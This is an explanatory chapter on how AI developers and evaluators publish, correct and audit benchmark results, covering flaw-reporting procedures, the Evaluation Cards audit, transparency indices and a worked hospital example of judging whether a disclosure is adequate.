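Safeguards can change within days. By 11 June 2026, two days after publishing the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had changed the safeguards for work on developing advanced language models. It also revised their description throughout the card (change log in Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

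Revising a benchmark can affect every score at once. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks to its original 170, removed 15 and updated 53, leaving 228. Time horizons from the old and new sets are therefore not directly comparable. METR still offers the old version's data for download, so readers can check earlier claims against the tasks used at the time.

Results from outside evaluators often arrive after a model's release. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that METR has limited capacity, so it may measure a model some time after release or not at all. A disclosure that the developer never updates will omit these later results, however important they are.

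### Two published results that needed correction

In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The card had included a chart of scores on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, and a statement that Anthropic had trained only on the benchmark's public training set. Anthropic had actually mixed the public training and test puzzles and trained on a new split of the two, so the model could have seen some of the puzzles behind the charted scores. Anthropic replaced the chart with the ARC Foundation's scores on a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on.

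The change log lists the date, the error and the replacement, so readers can see why the old chart was unreliable. But it doesn't show the old and new scores side by side, so readers have to find the earlier PDF to see how much the scores changed.

METR's correction concerned the analysis instead of the test. METR calculates time horizons from two fitted values: *h*, the horizon for 50% success, and *β*, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for a success rate *p* is

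h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that, until 3 March 2026, the software added a penalty to the fitting by mistake and so didn't find the best values of *h* and *β*. Small changes in these values can matter. If *h* is 10 hours, for example, lowering *β* from 1 to 0.8 reduces the horizon for 80% success from 2.5 hours to about 1.8 hours. An evaluator that has kept its item-level results can correct such a mistake without retesting any model.

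Some corrections change the stated test conditions but not the score. In its description of one Claude Opus 4.8 test, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". The same score now describes what the model can do with no limit on tokens, rather than within 1M tokens.

### A correction procedure

Someone who finds an error needs to know where to send it and what to include. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarises proposals from *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors. The 2025 paper calls the usual company email address inadequate and proposes an interface through which outsiders can report a flaw, anonymously if they wish, and stay in contact while the developer reproduces and fixes it. It also says developers should promise not to sue researchers who follow the published rules.

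The proposed *AI Flaw Report* identifies the system, gives the relevant times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names any policy it violates, and includes tags that help the developer set priorities. If the flaw concerns the model's answers, the report should also show how often it occurs, since "the model gave a dangerous dose in 14 of 200 attempts" is much more useful than a screenshot of one such answer.

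A flaw in one model often exists in others. In *coordinated flaw disclosure*, the finder first tells everyone who can fix the problem and agrees with them on when to publish. Longpre and Appel propose a central body that would pass each report to all affected companies. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee had set out a similar process in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), with an independent panel to settle disputes.

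A developer can start with its own procedure. These deadlines are suggestions for a company with a permanent evaluation team:

| Step | Deadline after the report | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | 2 working days | A named contact confirms receipt and gives the report a number |
| Check | 10 working days | The team tries to reproduce the error, and marks the result "disputed" if it needs longer |
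| Decision | 20 working days | The developer corrects the result, withdraws it, or explains why it stands |
| Appeal | 40 working days | Someone who didn't work on the evaluation reviews a rejected report |

An unfixed weakness in a safeguard needs a separate timetable, since its details should stay private until the fix. An error in a score needs no such delay. The public change log could then contain an entry like this:

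> On 28 April 2026, we corrected the 3 March snapshot's score on medical questions shown as photographed pages from 76% to 78% (912 to 936 right out of 1,200). The answer options were cut off in 48 photographs, so we photographed those pages again and repeated the 48 questions. The model now gets 36 of them right, up from 12. The score for typed questions does not change. An outside researcher reported the error on 14 April. The old record remains available and links to the new one.

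Every Eval Ever has proposed a similar rule for its database. Nobody may edit a record once it has been accepted. A corrected record gets a new identifier, and the old record stays, with a pointer to its replacement. Faulty records also stay, with a retraction label and a reason. When two valid tests disagree, the maintainers keep both results without choosing between them. The project had faced no such dispute when Batzner and colleagues described the rules, so the rules are still untested.

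### The cost to small developers

A team that uses one of the three supported harnesses can convert its logs with a short command, but a team with its own test scripts has to fill in the fields by hand or write a converter, which it may have to update when the schema changes. Answering flaw reports is ongoing work, and a five-person team can't promise a reply within two working days.

In return, small developers can reuse results that others have paid for. IBM Research cites an estimate that reproducing the whole database would cost up to $370,000, or about $1.60 per result, if the questions are short and the answers brief. At that rate, a small developer could rerun 15 such benchmarks for $24, so reusing those results saves little. Reuse saves much more on agent tests. Six published results on CocoaBench, a test of AI agents, cost about $1,300 in total to produce. A start-up can compare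 its own agent with all six for the price of one run, if the records contain enough detail to repeat the conditions.

Jan Batzner, who co-leads the project, told IBM Research that more complete records could especially benefit small providers. He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because a little-known company can't rely on its reputation to make its scores believable. For a small team, a sensible minimum is one summary record per published score, a public error-reporting page that someone checks every week, and a dated change log. The team can leave out flaw bounties and add item-level files only for safety tests and close comparisons with rivals, where a few grading errors could change the conclusion.

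## Judging whether a published disclosure is adequate

Even when a developer publishes and corrects its records carefully, someone else has to judge how much to rely on them. Suppose the hospital's purchasing team has the whole file on the medical model: the 84% figure, the coverage table, Harbour's report and the change log. The team has an afternoon to read it and cannot rerun the tests.

### Seven checks for a reader

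1. Find the claim. If the developer writes that its model "performs like a junior doctor", that is the claim to check, and the 84% is only evidence for it.
2. Trace the claim to a test. If there is no test behind it, the remaining checks have nothing to work on.
3. Check the conditions, such as the version, language, prompt, tools and safeguards. Each difference from the hospital's own use makes the score a weaker guide.
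4. See who ran the test, and on what terms.
5. Look for a second source. A leaderboard that repeats the developer's number doesn't count, because it relies on the same run.
6. Note what is absent. This works best if the team lists the tests it would expect before it opens the document, since a long card makes it easy to forget what it doesn't cover.
7. Ask what decision the evidence can bear.

The medical model does well on the first four checks if the claim is modest, such as that it knows medicine at exam level. It fails the fifth because Harbour tested only biological risk and nobody outside the company has repeated the exam. On the sixth, the team finds no test of medical knowledge in Portuguese or of everyday work such as summarising a patient's notes.

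### Ten fields in two published results

Real records are rarely as tidy as the invented one. *Evaluation Cards*, the project behind the five-level path for naming a score, prints two examples from its sources, one a result for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the other for OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights are private. The table shows which of ten fields each record contains.

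| Field | Kimi K2 Thinking, 84.3% on GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o, 71.3% on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name of the public repository, without a revision | Snapshot of 20 November 2024 |
| Serving platform | SGLang, software for running open models | "Unknown" |
| Test set | A named copy of the dataset | Benchmark name and a link to a file of scores |
| Number of items | Missing | Missing |
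| Prompt | Missing | Only that the model reasoned step by step |
| Sampling settings | Missing | Missing |
| Harness | WASP, version 0.3.0 | HELM, version "unknown" |
| Scoring rule | Share of multiple-choice answers that are right | Share right after step-by-step reasoning |
| Tester | Writer, an outside company | A Stanford research centre |
| Test date | 18 April 2026 | Missing |

Neither record, as printed, contains enough detail to repeat the test. The Kimi record is fuller because the tester had details such as the serving software to hand, which has little to do with the model's open weights. The GPT-4o record is a copy of published results, and the Stanford team keeps its own logs elsewhere, so a reader should follow the link before concluding that the tester withheld anything.

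Readers can fill some gaps with arithmetic. The full Kimi score is 0.843434..., with the last two digits repeating, which is exactly 167/198. GPQA has 448 questions and its Diamond subset has 198, so the model answered 167 of the Diamond questions correctly. The record omits the 95% Wilson interval, which is about 79% to 89%.

Some completed entries also need a second look. The dataset is a copy under a different account from that of the benchmark's makers, so a careful reader would compare it with the original. The record correctly labels Writer a third party, but Writer also sells its own models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists one of them, Palmyra X5. A rival has no obvious reason to inflate Kimi's score, so in this case Writer's competing interest makes the high score slightly more believable.

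Open weights help with the fifth check. Anyone who doubts the 84.3% can download the model and rerun the questions, given enough computing power. To recheck a GPT-4o result, they need OpenAI to keep the old snapshot available.

### How Evaluation Cards computes its signals

Checking ten fields by hand for each score is practical only when there are few scores. *Evaluation Cards* automates part of this work by combining test results from Every Eval Ever, benchmark descriptions from Auto-BenchmarkCards, and model details, such as release dates and sizes, from two public catalogues. Auto-BenchmarkCards uses a language model to draft each description from public documents and software to check it for factual consistency.

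The project team based its list of what to report on 730 recommendations from 52 papers, chosen from 748 candidates. The team left out decisions that leave no trace in published documents, such as pilot runs, so the tool can't be used to assess them.

For each result, the site shows four signals:

| Signal | Question | How the paper computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else repeat the run? | Flags a result if the temperature or the maximum response length is missing. Agent tests also need the harness, the plan and the limits |
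| Completeness | Is the benchmark documented? | Averages 28 fields, each worth 0 to 1. A field with four parts, two of them filled in, gets 0.5 |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Labels the tester as first-party, third-party or collaborative, notes whether anyone else reported it, and lists the benchmark's risk categories |
| Comparability | Do reported scores agree? | Flags a gap of more than 5% of the metric's range, between different setups or different testers |

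The EvalEval Coalition has since made the first signal stricter in some ways and looser in others. According to its *How the four signals are computed*, the signal now covers eight items: decoding (how the model picks its words), reasoning budget, output length, harness, harness version, context handling, test set and attempts. Each item counts as disclosed if any one of several fields is filled in.

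Testers can game a fixed rule like this, and the new definition has at least three weaknesses. A tester can satisfy the decoding item by publishing top-k without the temperature. The prompt isn't among the eight items, although naming the harness version identifies it for some standard tests. Two items, context handling and attempts, apply only if the record shows that the test used an agent, so a tester can avoid disclosing them by not mentioning the scaffold.

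Even a busy team acting in good faith will fill in the fields that clear the flag and stop there. The coalition reduces the temptation to do this by giving no letter grades or pass marks, but it shows a percentage at the top of each model's page, which people will treat as a grade. Readers can best guard against this by reading the entries in the record instead of relying on the flag.

### Two views of one model

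The site shows the same data in two views. The Summary view, for policymakers and other non-specialists, describes a missing field in a sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The Researcher view lists the missing fields by name, along with each source's score and settings.

The choice of view can change what a reader concludes. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*, the Summary view shows the median when a model has several results on one benchmark. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, three organisations have reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The Researcher view shows this disagreement, which the median would hide.

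The gap of 14.2 points, or 71 of the 500 questions, is too large to be due to chance. Two such scores would rarely differ by more than about 3 points by chance alone. The testers must have used different conditions, perhaps different reasoning settings under the same name, "GPT-5". A buyer can't use either score without knowing which setting they would be paying for.

GPT-5's page also shows how much the second-source check depends on the benchmark. In June 2026 it listed 213 results on 118 benchmarks from 19 organisations. Outside testers had supplied 186 of the results and OpenAI 27, but the only score for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, came from OpenAI. The temperature or the response limit was missing for 202 of the 213 results.

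A flagged disagreement can also be a mistake in the database. On MMLU-Pro, the project reports that "Llama 3.2" scored 20.9% according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, another tester. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so these may well be two different models. The project's matching software correctly matched 98.3% of model names in a sample of 200, 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names. If the errors were independent, it would match all three names correctly about 66% of the time. Common names are probably easier to match, so the real figure may be higher.

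### What the audit's percentages measure

In the same paper, the project used its signals to audit the public record as a whole. The corpus had 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results. The headline percentages are striking, but each has its own denominator:

| Finding | Out of |
|---|---|
| 96.5% lack at least one basic reproducibility field | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
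| Median documentation is 10.7% | 635 benchmarks |
| 98.2% have a single reporting party | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| 7.2% show scores that diverge | The 1.8% of pairs with several parties, or about 900 |
| 51.9% show scores that diverge | 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric |

The first finding shows that tests in the database are hard to repeat, but it is weaker evidence about what developers published. Most results in Every Eval Ever are copied from other sources, so the temperature field is empty if a developer gave the temperature in a paragraph and the contributor copied only the score. The same problem affects the comparison between developers and outside testers. For 180 pairs that both had reported, developers' records had none of the basic fields and outsiders' records had 16.6% of them on average. *Evaluation Cards* treats these patterns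 as properties of the public record itself, which isn't justified without checking the original documents.

The second finding, a median of 10.7%, or about three of 28 fields, needs even more care. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from Auto-BenchmarkCards, so the median benchmark had none. On GPT-5's page, benchmarks with a description averaged 93% and those without averaged 11%. If these averages held for all 635, the mean would be about 38%, with hardly any benchmark near it. The 10.7% mostly reflects how many benchmarks the tool has described so far. Someone judging a particular benchmark should look for its original paper before calling it undocumented.

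The single reporting party in the third finding is usually an outsider, not the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. A second source would be most useful for agent benchmarks, where developers are most often the only source and where the scaffold and budget can change a score substantially.

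The last two figures look contradictory because they have different denominators, although the paper introduces the second with "equivalently". The 7.2% is roughly 65 of the 900 or so pairs with several parties. The software could compare scores only where the parties had used the same metric, and it found 181 such groups, of which 94 diverged. Those groups belong to at most 181 pairs, so at least 700 or so of the 900 pairs had nothing to compare. The 7.2% figure counts them as "no divergence", even though nobody knows whether their scores agree. Among the pairs that the software could compare, at least 65 of 181, or 36%, diverged.

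The 51.9% figure is the better guide to what happens when two organisations report the same thing, and the 7.2% figure is too reassuring. Even the 51.9% figure may not apply to other results, because people may be more likely to retest a score that looks odd.

The 5% threshold also treats all tests the same, regardless of size. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, and two organisations each run it on the same 30 questions. A difference of two questions is 6.7 points, enough for a flag, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 60% of the time. On a test with 12,000 questions, a gap of four points would almost certainly be real but would get no flag. For any comparison that matters, readers should work out the uncertainty themselves.

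The paper has some inconsistencies of its own, though they don't change its main findings much. The abstract gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results, while the main text gives 12 and 101,955. As written, the formula for divergence also groups testers by type, so two outside organisations would count as a single party, but the Llama example compares them separately.

The corpus later grew to 134,652 combinations, and the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* put the share with an undisclosed setup item at 78%. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 96.5%, because the eight-item definition had replaced the old one in the meantime. Cross-party divergence was 21%. A guide for policymakers from the EvalEval Coalition puts the share of scores with complete setup documentation at about 3%, while the homepage implies 22%. Anyone who quotes the site should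 give the snapshot date and the definition used at the time.

### What developers leave out

The sixth check is harder to automate, because a database can't contain results from a test nobody ran. In *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the EvalEval Coalition sensibly leaves the cell for a missing result empty, never estimates a score, and treats the gap as a claim the developer has not made. To interpret the gap, though, a reader needs to know what other developers report.

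The broadest comparison is an annual scoring of companies by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators: 34 on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information.

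The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Still, several companies' scores fell sharply, including Mistral's by 37 points and Meta's by 29. Some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish, as AI21 Labs did with its training computation.

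A company's total score is a poor measure of how well it discloses its evaluations. Only nine of the 100 indicators directly concern test results, their reproducibility or outside testers, so a company could fail all nine and still score 91. The findings on those nine are more useful to a reader than the ranking. Companies usually published capability and risk evaluations, but often didn't describe their methods in enough detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Unless a developer provides that information, a reader should consider contamination possible on every public benchmark.

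The Index also partly measures effort, since companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. It covers models from when it was compiled, such as Claude 4, o3 and Llama 4, so it can't show how good a current card is.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at a narrower set of tests. It examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources. The abstract describes all 248 as third-party, but 17 came entirely from developers and 20 mixed developers' own results with results for other companies' models, which leaves 211 third-party sources.

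Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "We check for X", 2 for a concrete result with few details about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. The criteria were adapted for environmental and financial costs.

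Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The researchers found most outside studies by searching for each topic, and a paper about bias is unlikely to score 0 on bias. But they counted developers' reports even when those didn't mention the topic. The averages therefore show that developers often omit these tests and that outsiders describe theirs well, but not that an outside test is three times as thorough as a developer's.

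Some topics were nearly absent. Only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned the labour behind data and moderation, and outsiders can't supply the missing information because only the company knows whom it hired and on what terms. Environmental reporting fell from an average of 2.25 for four models in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for eleven models in the same quarter of 2025.

That decline helps readers of a card judge whether an omission is a choice. Reuel and colleagues conclude that privacy and labour lack reliable methods of measurement, so developers may leave them out for that reason. That explanation doesn't fit environmental costs, which developers had reported before. One of the ten people the researchers interviewed at developers said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A reader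 can apply the same reasoning to a single company by checking its older cards. If a test has disappeared between versions, the company knows how to run it and has chosen either to stop running it or not to publish the results. Meta, for instance, reported bias tests in detail for Llama 1 and 2 but mentioned them only vaguely in its latest release.

The researchers acknowledge that publishing gaps like these may encourage superficial compliance. On their scale, a developer can rise from 0 to 1 on a topic by adding the sentence "We check for bias." This raises the developer's average score, but a 1 is no more useful than a 0 for a purchasing decision. A purchasing team that ignores anything below a concrete result gives developers no reason to write such sentences.

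### Complete records of poor tests

A more serious objection to these scores, and to STREAM's, is that a bad test can score perfectly if it is fully reported. Reuel and colleagues assessed whether developers had reported their tests and in how much detail, and left the soundness of the tests for later work. They give the example of a bias test that recognises only two genders, which could get a 3 if described in full. *Evaluation Cards* has the same limit and warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as proof of good evaluation.

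The objection is correct, so readers have to judge both whether they know what the tester did and whether the test was good enough for their purpose. Counting fields can't answer the second question. Disclosure also doesn't guarantee that readers will notice a fault, as the virology scores for o3 showed.

Suppose the hospital has two pieces of evidence: the 84% exam score, reported with every field filled in, and a short letter from another hospital, which had the model summarise 60 sets of patient notes and found serious errors in nine. The letter doesn't give the model version, the prompt or the doctors' marking instructions. It would get a very low score for completeness but, unlike the exam, it concerns the work that the hospital wants done.

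The letter can't establish the error rate, since the 95% interval runs from 8% to 26% even if the 60 cases were typical. It still gives the team enough reason to stop and ask questions. When the decision is whether to trust a model with patients, a favourable result needs better documentation than an unfavourable one. If the letter had reported no errors, the same missing details would have made it nearly useless, because a tester could have chosen easy notes or corrected the summaries first.

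Completeness is still worth measuring, because without the record the hospital couldn't have discovered that the 84% came from exam questions. The coalition says its site doesn't replace an audit, and describes what it offers as a measure of "how auditable a claim currently is".

### What the evidence can support

The last check depends on who is asking. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, borrow a test from financial reporting: information is *material* if leaving it out or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. Benchmark results may be useful to researchers or customers, they argue, but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope has it as a client.)

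Their point about audiences is sound, though it understates what policymakers need, since a regulator that sets a capability threshold has to understand the tests behind it. It also applies within a single organisation. The hospital may have to make several decisions about the same model, and the same disclosure can be adequate for one and useless for the next:

| Decision | Is the medical model's disclosure enough? | What is missing |
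|---|---|---|
| Put the model on a shortlist | Yes, for work in English | Nothing, if rivals took the same exam under similar conditions |
| Try it on old, anonymised notes | Yes, since a mistake harms nobody | Nothing that the trial itself won't show |
| Let doctors use its summaries after checking them | No | Error rates on real notes, and how often doctors catch the errors |
| Let it advise patients alone | No | An outside test of advice to patients, with safeguards as in real use |
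| Use it in a Lisbon clinic | No | Any test of medical knowledge in Portuguese |

A disclosure has to meet a higher standard when a wrong decision could do more harm or would be harder to reverse. The hospital can easily change a shortlist, so one well-described score from the developer is enough. For unsupervised advice, a second score from the developer would add almost nothing, however well documented, because the hospital needs a different kind of test, run by someone other than the developer.

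A team that finds the disclosure inadequate can ask the developer for the missing facts. A short list will work better than a general request for transparency, and each item should be a fact that could change the decision. For supervised use, the hospital might ask for the error rate on 200 real sets of notes, measured with the version and prompt it would use. If the developer has no such result, the hospital can run the trial itself and publish the record, so that the next hospital has a second source.
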